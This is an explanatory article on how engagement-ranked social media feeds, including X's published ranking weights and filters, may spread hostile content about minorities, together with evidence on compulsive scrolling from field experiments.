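# Engagement-ranked feeds, echo chambers and stereotypes about minorities

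## What feeds are claimed to do to minorities

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On the large platforms, software called a recommender system uses data on past behaviour to select and order posts for each user. One part of it, the ranker, scores the candidate posts and orders them mostly by how likely the user is to click, watch, like, reply to or share them, actions known collectively as engagement. Human rights groups, United Nations officials, legislators and researchers have argued that ordering posts this way harms minorities by spreading hostile and false posts about them, hardening opinion against them and, in the worst cases, contributing to violence.

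### From friends' latest posts to strangers' videos

Before Facebook launched its News Feed on 5 September 2006, users went from profile to profile to see what their friends had posted (Fortune, 2016). The first social media feeds were reverse-chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Such feeds are easy to build, and users always know why they are seeing a given post (Brookings, *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms*).

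Facebook and Twitter then let people reshare posts from their feeds, which neither had allowed in the 2000s. A post could now spread from friend to friend and reach readers who had never heard of its author, so a rumour about a minority could go viral even if no algorithm ranked the feed.

Facebook began ranking its feed in 2009 and Twitter in February 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. Instagram followed in March 2016, when its 400 million monthly users were sharing some 80 million photos a day. Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) justified the change by saying that people were missing 70% of their feeds on average. It promised that every post would still be there, in a different order. But if people see only 30% of the posts in their feeds, the order largely determines which ones they see.

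In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rank posts by engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether users are content and come back next month, but neither goal helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because every post yields an immediate record of whether the user reacted. Engineers know that it is an imperfect proxy for the larger goals.

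Most recently, feeds have shifted from friends' posts to strangers' videos. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns both apps. They spend most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks. The court attributed the shift to causes including faster mobile data, better AI, friend lists full of half-forgotten acquaintances, and competition from TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018 with a feed based on users' interests instead of their friendships. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021.

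Following used to filter what people saw. Someone who followed nobody hostile to Muslims saw anti-Muslim posts only if a friend passed them on. In a feed of strangers' videos, the ranker can show that person anti-Muslim posts without a friend sharing them, and it can also keep such posts away from someone whose friends post little else.

### Bubbles, chambers and the words for bias

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content produced by personalised selection. An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly meet views they already share, whether by their own choice or an algorithm's. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had applied that phrase to the internet a decade before Pariser's book. For example, a man who gets his news from a group chat of old schoolfriends who all resent immigrants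 is in an echo chamber, even though no algorithm created it. If a woman has friends of every opinion but her feed's algorithm shows her only the posts she agrees with, she is in a filter bubble.

Many writers use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, attribute the difference largely to discipline, with media scholars preferring one term and information-retrieval researchers the other. The distinction still matters, because a new ranker might burst a filter bubble in someone's feed but would not change an echo chamber in a group chat.

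Three further terms, stereotype, prejudice and discrimination, describe what people think, feel and do about an out-group, a group they do not belong to. In France, posts on social media falsely accused Roma of kidnapping a child in a white van, and physical attacks on Roma followed, according to Fernand de Varennes, then the UN's expert on minority issues (de Varennes (2021), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on minority issues*). The belief that Roma steal children is a stereotype, a generalised belief about the members of a group. Disliking Roma because they are Roma is prejudice. Discrimination is unequal treatment, such as a landlord turning a family away because they are Roma. The van story was fake news, a fabricated report of a single event, and the existing stereotype probably made it easier to believe.

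Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination can each exist without the others. Some stereotypes are flattering, and people can hold an unflattering one without wishing the group any harm. A landlord who has nothing against Roma may refuse a Roma family because he fears what his other tenants will say. Many prejudiced people never have a flat to let, so they can't discriminate in this way.

### The claimed chain of causes

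The argument that leads from a ranker to an attack on a minority has six steps.

1. Behaviour trains the ranker. The system records what a user clicks, watches and shares, and predicts from those records what will get a reaction next time. Its recommendations shape the user's next actions, which become new training data. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.
2. The ranker holds attention. Posts that the system picks in this way keep people scrolling for longer than they intended, and some of them compulsively.
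3. The feed narrows. Each reaction brings more of the same, and other subjects and opinions drop out.
4. Hostile and false posts about minorities rise. Anger and fear draw comments and shares, and a ranker that counts comments and shares moves such posts up.
5. Attitudes harden. People who see a group again and again as criminals or invaders come to believe it, or to dislike the group more than they did.
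6. Some people act. They discriminate, harass or attack.

Parts of this argument are common in scholarship and official reports. Bojić, Zarić and Žikić, in *Worrying Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, concluded that recommender systems might increase internet addiction and social polarisation, though they also expected political communication to improve. De Varennes covers the later steps of the argument, writing that social media can surround people with like-minded users and so strengthen racist views, and that "hate speech begets hate crimes". He also reported that, where data exist, about 70% or more of the targets of online hate speech or of hate crimes belong to minorities, but that figure has no bearing on whether feed ranking made things worse.

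Each step can be true or false independently of the others. A teenager may scroll compulsively through nothing but football. A feed can promote hostile posts and still cover many topics, so that a slur against migrants appears between a recipe and a cousin's wedding photos. A reader may see such slurs every day and come away disgusted with the people who post them. And a rumour can start a riot by word of mouth, as rumours did long before ranked feeds existed. What people see in a ranked feed, what they come to believe and what they do are therefore separate questions.

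Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes nearly the whole argument about a single case, that of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against them, killing thousands and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In the years before, people with links to the army and to radical Buddhist nationalist groups had flooded Facebook with posts that portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman invaders. Amnesty International argues that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted these posts because they drew engagement. Facebook also released "flower speech" stickers, which users could put on hateful posts as a plea for peace. But according to an activist who had promoted the stickers, the algorithms counted each one as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and made the post more visible.

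Leaked company documents support part of this account. In one from August 2019, an employee who has since left wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant reason why hate speech flourished on the platform. This is evidence about what the ranking showed people, but it is far harder to say how much the ranking added to the killing. The army organised the campaign, and discrimination against the Rohingya was long-standing. In mid-2014 Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country, so many hateful posts would have stayed up however the feed was ranked. The UN's fact-finding mission called the role of social media significant, but asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to real discrimination and violence. Meta conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its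 platform to incite violence. When Amnesty International asked what it had done about its algorithms before 2017, the company cited pending litigation and gave no details.

British authorities drew similar conclusions from the riots of summer 2024. After three children were killed in Southport, false claims about the crime spread online, and some rioters targeted mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, saw the riots as a demonstration of how algorithmic recommendations can drive divisive narratives, according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launches inquiry into social media, misinformation* (2024). The committee of MPs then investigated and blamed the platforms' business models, which it said reward the spread of dangerous content and had endangered public safety. The law firm Wiggin's *Social media, misinformation, and harmful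 algorithms* quotes the finding. Here too the posts preceded the violence, but nobody could observe what would have happened that week if the feeds had been ranked differently.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The campaign group Avaaz examined 800 Facebook posts about Assam, in north-eastern India, and found a preponderance of hate speech against Bengali immigrants. By its count, which de Varennes cites, the posts had about 5.4 million views. This figure measures reach rather than amplification, which is the extra exposure a post gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline, often the reverse-chronological feed. We can't tell from it whether the posts would have had, say, four million views or six million in a feed sorted by time.

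A simulation supplies the missing comparison artificially. Researchers write a program in which imaginary users read posts and pass them on according to fixed rules, then change one rule and run it again. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a post reached almost as many people as before when the program cut each user's chance of seeing it by 10%, but its reach fell tenfold when the cut was 20%. Simulations are good at exposing such surprises, but they show what would happen if people followed the program's rules, which real people may not do.

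An audit tests a live recommender from outside, using test accounts or data that real users hand over. In November 2026 the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, reported that it watched antisemitic videos on a new Instagram account and that within an hour the feed showed almost nothing else (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*). Meta replied that the report contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*). An audit with test accounts can establish what the ranker serves to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many real users behave that way or whether the feed changes their attitudes.

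The best evidence of how feeds affect people comes from randomised field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the groups some weeks later. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feed. Platforms can run similar comparisons on their own users. Facebook, for example, withholds all advertising from a small group, who spend 7% more time on the platform. These experiments are limited in scale and duration. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers for two months does not change how politicians and publishers behave or what everyone else sees. If ranking has led politicians to post more abuse, volunteers in both groups will still see abusive politicians.

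In a natural experiment, an outside event assigns people to the groups being compared. The court in the Meta case considered a 2021 outage of the company's apps and India's ban on TikTok, both of which showed where people went when an app disappeared. Such events can affect whole populations and last for years, which makes them the main hope for studying something as rare as violence. But researchers have to argue that nothing else changed at the same time, or that the affected places would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest. A ban or an outage also removes the entire platform, so a study of access to Facebook doesn't isolate the effects of its ranker. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) points out that the effects of social media also depend on moderation and on other ways of finding content. Stray and his co-authors, some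 of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, listed the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

### Reading the numbers

Much of the survey evidence uses a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a group, such as Muslims or Republicans, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Affective polarisation is the gap between the ratings people give their own party and the opposing one.

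Other studies use other scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The conversion is a simple division:

effect = (average in the group with the new feed − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that ratings of a minority have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a changed feed lowers the average rating from 60 to 58. The effect is −2 ÷ 20, or −0.1 standard deviations, which is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of this size moves a person from the middle of the population to a point where about 54% of people are warmer towards the minority than he is. With a shift of half a standard deviation, about 69% would be warmer than he is.

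"No detectable effect" means that the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The true effect may not be zero, but larger studies can rule out smaller effects. With the same spread of 20 points and 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is just under 2 points either way, so a result near zero makes a 5-point change very unlikely. With 50 people in each group, the margin is about 8 points, so the same result would not rule out a 5-point change.

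Even a large study measures an average, so it can miss a change in the few people who might become violent. If a feed turned one user in 10,000 fiercely against a minority, lowering that user's rating of the group by 50 points, and had no effect on anyone else, the average rating would fall by 0.005 points. No survey would detect that, but in a country with 50 million users, it would mean 5,000 people had turned against the minority.

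## How a feed learns from its users' behaviour

On most large platforms, users' behaviour trains the recommender system in a repeating cycle. The system logs what users do, gathers candidate posts, predicts how a given user would respond to each one, and combines those predictions into a score. It then filters out some posts, arranges the rest on the screen and retrains on the reactions. The cycle is easiest to see on X, formerly Twitter, because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

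### Logging behaviour and gathering posts

X's ranker learns from likes, replies and reposts, and from less obvious actions, such as opening a photo, copying a post's link or staying on a post for a long time. Antipov (2026) lists these actions in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), along with the complaints that X counts: reporting a post, blocking or muting its author, and tapping "not interested". Some platforms rely heavily on how long users spend on a post. In 2021 TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video, as well as whether they would like it or comment (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

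A log of users' behaviour records what people did but not why. If two people each watch 40 seconds of a video that calls Roma thieves, one agreeing with it and the other appalled, they leave the same record.

Next the system gathers candidate posts. According to *X algorithm*, xAI's public description of the code, X draws them mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the version X released in August 2026, puts the number at a few thousand per request. Fifty remain after scoring, and 35 appear in the feed.

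Posts from followed accounts are easy to find, but strangers' posts are harder because there are millions of them and the user has never reacted to any. Stray and colleagues note that recommender systems grew out of the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which suggests to each person what people with similar tastes have liked. Matrix factorisation is the classic way to do this.

Imagine a huge table with a row for each user, a column for each post, and a number wherever a user has reacted to a post. Nearly all the cells are empty, since nobody sees more than a sliver of what others publish. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps with predictions. It gives each user a short list of numbers, called a vector, and gives each post a vector of the same length. To predict a reaction, it multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results:

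predicted reaction = (user's 1st number × post's 1st number) + (user's 2nd number × post's 2nd number) + …

Suppose the vectors have only two positions, and the first turns out to track gardening and the second anger about immigration. Ana, a keen gardener, has the vector (0.9, 0.1). A post about pruning roses has (0.8, 0), so her predicted reaction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. A post that calls migrants parasites has (0.1, 0.9), so her predicted reaction is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The feed therefore ranks the post about roses higher for Ana.

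The numbers start out random. After each logged reaction, training adjusts both vectors slightly so that the prediction moves closer to what the user did. Nobody assigns meanings to the positions in the vectors. Real systems use far more than two positions, and many of them have no obvious meaning. The software can group posts that attack migrants without having a concept of a migrant, as long as the same people tend to react to those posts.

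Basic matrix factorisation can't learn a useful vector for a new post because nobody has reacted to it yet. Two-tower retrieval avoids this problem by using other information, such as the post's text and author. One neural network, the item tower, turns that information into a vector, and another, the user tower, does the same with a person's history. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the person engages with the post and further apart when they don't. The system can compute the posts' vectors in advance, so when someone opens the app, it only has to compute that person's vector and find the posts closest to it. X's model, Phoenix, uses this method to retrieve posts by strangers. It builds each viewer's vector from their recent actions and a longer-lasting representation of them.

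### Predicting the next action

The ranker then predicts what the user would do with each post on the shortlist. Twitter's 2023 ranker used hundreds of features that engineers had devised by hand. One feature in such a system might be how often the user had liked the same author's posts before. X's January 2026 code replaced these features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the company announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

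Models of this kind process a user's past actions in order, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence, and predict the next one. The order can matter a great deal. Suppose a man has liked cooking videos for a year, and tonight he watches four clips about a stabbing by an asylum seeker. Most of his history is still about cooking, but if the model has learned from millions of other histories that people who watch four such clips usually watch a fifth, it will give a fifth a high probability.

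According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ranker makes about sixty separate predictions per post rather than a single estimate of relevance. These range from the chance of a like to the number of seconds the user will spend looking. It also scores each post separately, so the predictions don't account for the posts that will appear above or below it.

### Turning predictions into a score

To put posts in order, the ranker needs one number for each. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

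score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights. They settle, for example, how many likes a reply is worth.

Twitter first published its ranking weights in spring 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing interpreted the original files as counting a reply as much as 27 retweets. Twitter soon replaced those weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with in turn, and about −369 for a report.

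Now take two posts competing for a place in someone's feed. One is a friend's photo, which the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. The other is a hostile post about a minority, with a 3% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the revised 2023 weights, the scores are:

friend's photo: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.0675 ≈ 0.12

hostile post: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42

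The hostile post scores more than three times as high, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Almost all of its score comes from the chance of a reply, and the formula counts a reply supporting the author the same as one calling him a racist. These probabilities are invented, so the example shows only that a post people like less can score higher. Measurements are needed to establish whether hostile posts draw replies at such rates.

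Facebook had made a similar choice five years earlier, in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive scrolling. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction such as love or anger earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. If the replies in the example were substantial comments, the photo would score 0.25 and the hostile post 0.93 before that adjustment.

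Facebook's ranking also counted an angry reaction to a post as five likes. The company cut this to four likes later in 2018, and in 2020 it reduced all emoji reactions to one and a half. In September 2020 it reduced the weight of anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two likes each. Its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence after this change.

### What X changed in 2026

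X left the weights out of the code it released in January 2026, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted", Engadget reported. Despite the move to a transformer, the May version still used the weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale.

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5. Sending a post in a private message was also worth 5, following its author 4, and copying its link 20. The weights for negative responses were larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

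The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of people who already have. Some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them, Antipov reports. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight its probability would barely affect the score.

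Two further rules in the August code change the outcome of the worked example. If two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. The system also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow.

| Rules applied | Friend's photo | Hostile post |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's revised 2023 weights | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| X's August 2026 weights alone | 0.08 | 0.17 |
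| The same, with the bonus for the friend and the discount for a stranger | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With all the August rules in force, the photo ranks above the hostile post if the post comes from a stranger. If the post comes from an account the user follows, it isn't discounted and ranks narrowly above the photo, with a score of 0.17.

Complaints can also reverse the order. On the August weights alone, the hostile post leads by 0.09 points. A 1-in-2,600 chance that the user will report it would cancel that lead (0.09 ÷ 234 ≈ 0.0004), as would a 1-in-480 chance of a tap on "not interested". These chances are predicted for each viewer, so someone who has reported such posts before will probably see fewer of them. The penalty barely lowers the ranking of these posts for a viewer who enjoys them, because that viewer has almost no predicted chance of complaining.

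X has kept changing how much each action counts. By December 2026 a like was worth 0.708, and "not interested" had gone down in four steps to −55.72, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies. By X's description, a post with this label gets no points for predicted replies, so the hostile post in the example would lose nearly all its score. Mick thought the rule was probably live but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. X has also built a rule for what it calls "negativity", but has left it switched off. It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes or an unusual number of link clicks.

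### Filtering and display

Some filters run before scoring and remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. Others run after scoring and use labels that X attaches to posts, for instance for spam, insults, incitement to hatred or violent speech. Because these later filters can remove posts, the system selects 50 to fill 35 places.

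X applies stricter rules to strangers' posts than to posts from followed accounts. Following an author removes 26 of the checks, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The justification is that a classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible will also catch innocent posts, and hiding a post is worse when the user asked to see it. As a result, X can remove a post from recommendations while the author's followers still see it. In December, according to Mick, X treated posts labelled as insulting people this way. Such a label may therefore make little difference to what someone sees if they follow accounts that abuse a minority.

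Between scoring and the label checks, the system adjusts the ranking so that no single author or theme fills the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones no less than 25%. A variety step then favours high-scoring posts that differ from one another. The trade-off between score and variety depends on a setting from 0 to 1, which X had at 0.65 in August. At 1, only the score counts. The author penalty does not affect ten accounts that each post one attack on the same group. The variety step may reduce how many of those posts appear, but only if the software measures them as similar.

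After ranking, X still moves ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable content. As the user scrolls, X logs their behaviour again.

### New posts and new accounts

A ranker gets reactions only to posts it shows. If it initially predicts low engagement for a post, few people see the post, so there are few reactions that could prove the prediction wrong. Recommender systems therefore show some posts partly to learn about them, a practice called exploration.

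In X's August code, the system could lift one post per feed to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, but a new post could benefit only during its first two hours or 200 views, and only among people who read its language. Early likes helped determine which posts got the chance.

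The August code also contained a more refined method, switched off by default, called a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who has to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. Suppose one post has 2 likes from 10 views and another has 30 likes from 200. The second post's like rate is probably close to 15%. The first post's rate looks like 20%, but with so few views it could easily be 5% or 40%. The bandit draws a plausible rate at random for each post and shows the post with the higher draw, so a post with few views keeps getting chances until its rate is clear. This helps unknown authors, whether they post poems or slurs that no filter has caught. The reactions of the first few dozen viewers strongly affect how often the post is shown afterwards.

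New accounts pose a similar problem, since the system has no history from which to predict. It can use other information, which on X includes the topics a person follows, "starter packs" of suggested accounts, and the internet address, which gives a rough location. X's code also has a setting for brand-new users that multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001, which in practice fills the feed with posts from followed accounts until the system has more data. This setting was off by default in August. Without such a setting, a new user's first few actions strongly affect the feed, because the system has no earlier actions to weigh them against. This is consistent with what the Nexus Project reported about its new Instagram account, whose feed became almost entirely antisemitic within an hour.

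### Retraining on everyone's reactions

Each round of reactions becomes training data for the next version of the model. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes a new way to change a model, tried at Pinterest. An AI agent inspected a trained two-tower model used for image search, directly edited the numbers it had learned, and kept the changes that improved its predictions. In live tests, which still measured success by engagement, the edits raised the number of items each user saved from the model's results by 8.4% to 10.7%.

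Published code reveals little about what a model has learned from this data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. A post's score on X depends on both the weight given to a reply and the probability, estimated by the live model, that a given user will reply. Outsiders can read the weight but not, for example, the probability that a given user will reply to a post about Muslims.

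Companies pool data from all their users because no individual supplies enough. Most people rarely or never report a post, so nobody could use one person's record to estimate a 1-in-2,600 chance of reporting one. The model has to estimate it from the records of people who have behaved in similar ways.

Pooling also means that one person's behaviour changes what others see. Ana's predicted reaction to the post about migrants was 0.18. If she comes across it anyway and likes it, which counts as 1, the prediction was too low by 0.82. Training corrects part of the error by moving the post's vector towards hers. If each correction is a tenth of the error times Ana's own numbers, the post's gardening number rises by 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.07, from 0.1 to 0.17. Ben, another gardener, has the vector (0.8, 0) and has never reacted to anything about immigration. Although he has done nothing,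 his predicted reaction to the post rises from 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to about 0.14, and the post moves up his list.

Ana's vector also shifts. Her number for anger about immigration rises from 0.1 to 0.17, which raises her predicted engagement with every post of that kind, so she is more likely to see another. This feedback loop can narrow a feed if it runs for long enough. In a real system one like has a far smaller effect, but the same process runs for millions of users at once.

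According to Antipov, X's own comments in the code confirm that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. Antipov also reports that a complaint counts towards ranking only if the post appeared in the complainer's home feed. X presents this rule as protection against organised groups that share a link to a post and report it en masse. This design also limits what members of a minority can achieve by reporting abuse. Their reports may clear abusive posts from their own feeds and from those of people who behave like them, while people with different habits continue to see them. If a minority makes up 1% of users, the other 99% supply most of the reactions from which the model learns how people respond to posts about that minority.

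## How ranking for engagement fosters compulsive use

A ranker trained on behaviour shows people more of whatever they watch, including videos they later wish they had skipped. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. They argue that even a company trying only to make its users happy could make them worse off if it inferred what they want from what they do.

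### Two selves and one feed

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to each post first. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing it may lose control later.

Four numbers describe a session:

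- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

The averages are then:

posts seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

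considered benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the posts the user wanted, and the part with p covers the overrun, where each post gives the user nothing and costs them W. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the reflective self wants ten posts on average and gains a net 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts seen | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
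| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

As posts become more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. Once moreishness passes about 0.91, a visit would leave the user worse off, so they stop opening the app. A company that tracked only session length would see it nearly double and then drop to zero. This pattern may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

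Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the user again sees 14 posts, but the benefit is 14 instead of 6. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length. It could learn more by asking users whether they regret the time they spent, or by checking whether people open the app less often while staying longer. Researchers have found a similar mismatch on X between what the ranking favours and what users value.

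People who scroll for longer than they intended also see more posts about minorities. If one post in ten is hostile to a minority, a user who means to stop after ten posts but views 14 sees an average of 1.4 hostile posts instead of one, even if the ranker doesn't favour hostile posts. The system also logs the four posts the user didn't mean to view and trains on them along with the rest.

The model leaves a lot out. In it, users correctly predict how much longer than planned they will scroll, feeds don't adapt to them during a session, and one day's scrolling has no effect on the next day's.

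### The parts that act together

The ranker can raise p by choosing more tempting posts. The interface can also raise p by removing the moments when the reflective self might step in, so autoplay raises p even if the posts stay the same.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how this works on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. The app opens on a full-screen video that is already playing. Each video repeats until the user swipes to the next one, and the feed is endless. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours on the app.

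Notifications can draw people back to an app after they have closed it. In the two-selves model, opening the app is a reflective decision, but a notification can make it an impulsive one.

Most swipes bring up something forgettable, but occasionally one brings up something the user really enjoys. According to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026), unpredictable rewards make people more likely to repeat an action in the hope of another reward, and may gradually make it harder to stop. In a feed, this effect depends on both the ranker, which determines how often a swipe is rewarded, and the interface, which makes swiping again almost effortless.

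Users who want a different feed have to keep working at it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* and found that marking videos "Not interested" was the most effective explicit way to get rid of a topic, but the option was buried in the interface. Once accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic dominated many of their feeds again.

### How much scrolling people don't want

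The best-known measurement of unwanted use comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements, installed an app on their Android phones to record screen time, and then randomly assigned them to two treatments, each with a comparison group.

The first treatment tested whether use was habit-forming. For three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Cutting back also made it easier to use the apps less later. Six weeks after the payments ended, participants were still using them for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

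The other treatment tested self-control. Participants could set daily limits for each app, and the phone blocked an app once they reached its limit. 89% set limits without being paid to, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests that they did not always stop using apps when they meant to.

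Allcott and his co-authors fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure ranged from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future, unlike the clear-sighted users in the two-selves model.

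Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction*, a later account of the experiment, that it took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so a tool buried in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. Overuse doesn't necessarily mean net harm. They put its cost at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to their American users. The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much of the unwanted 31% was due to ranking.

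### Switching off the ranker

More recent experiments have switched off personalisation but kept the endless scroll. Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, in *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), had 88 TikTok users spend a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. The study had no control group, so some of the drop in use may have come from people watching their own habits more closely as the study went on.

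*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a larger two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without personalisation. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use of TikTok. It had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation, though two weeks is a short time for either to change.

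An earlier four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, compared using the app without personalisation to not using it at all. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), people who had gone without personalisation used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped using Douyin altogether showed no significant change in use afterwards. This suggests that people can lose the habit of using a feed by finding it dull, not just by staying away. Gong and Li report in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* that switching off recommendations on short-video apps made young men more patient but had no effect on young women.

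These studies, along with an experiment in India where use also fell when personalisation was removed, make a good case that ranking increases the time people spend. They are weaker evidence that it increases *unwanted* time, because removing personalisation makes a feed worse as well as less tempting, and people reasonably spend less time on a worse feed. However, the Dutch researchers' participants felt more in control, which suggests that part of the lost time was unwanted.

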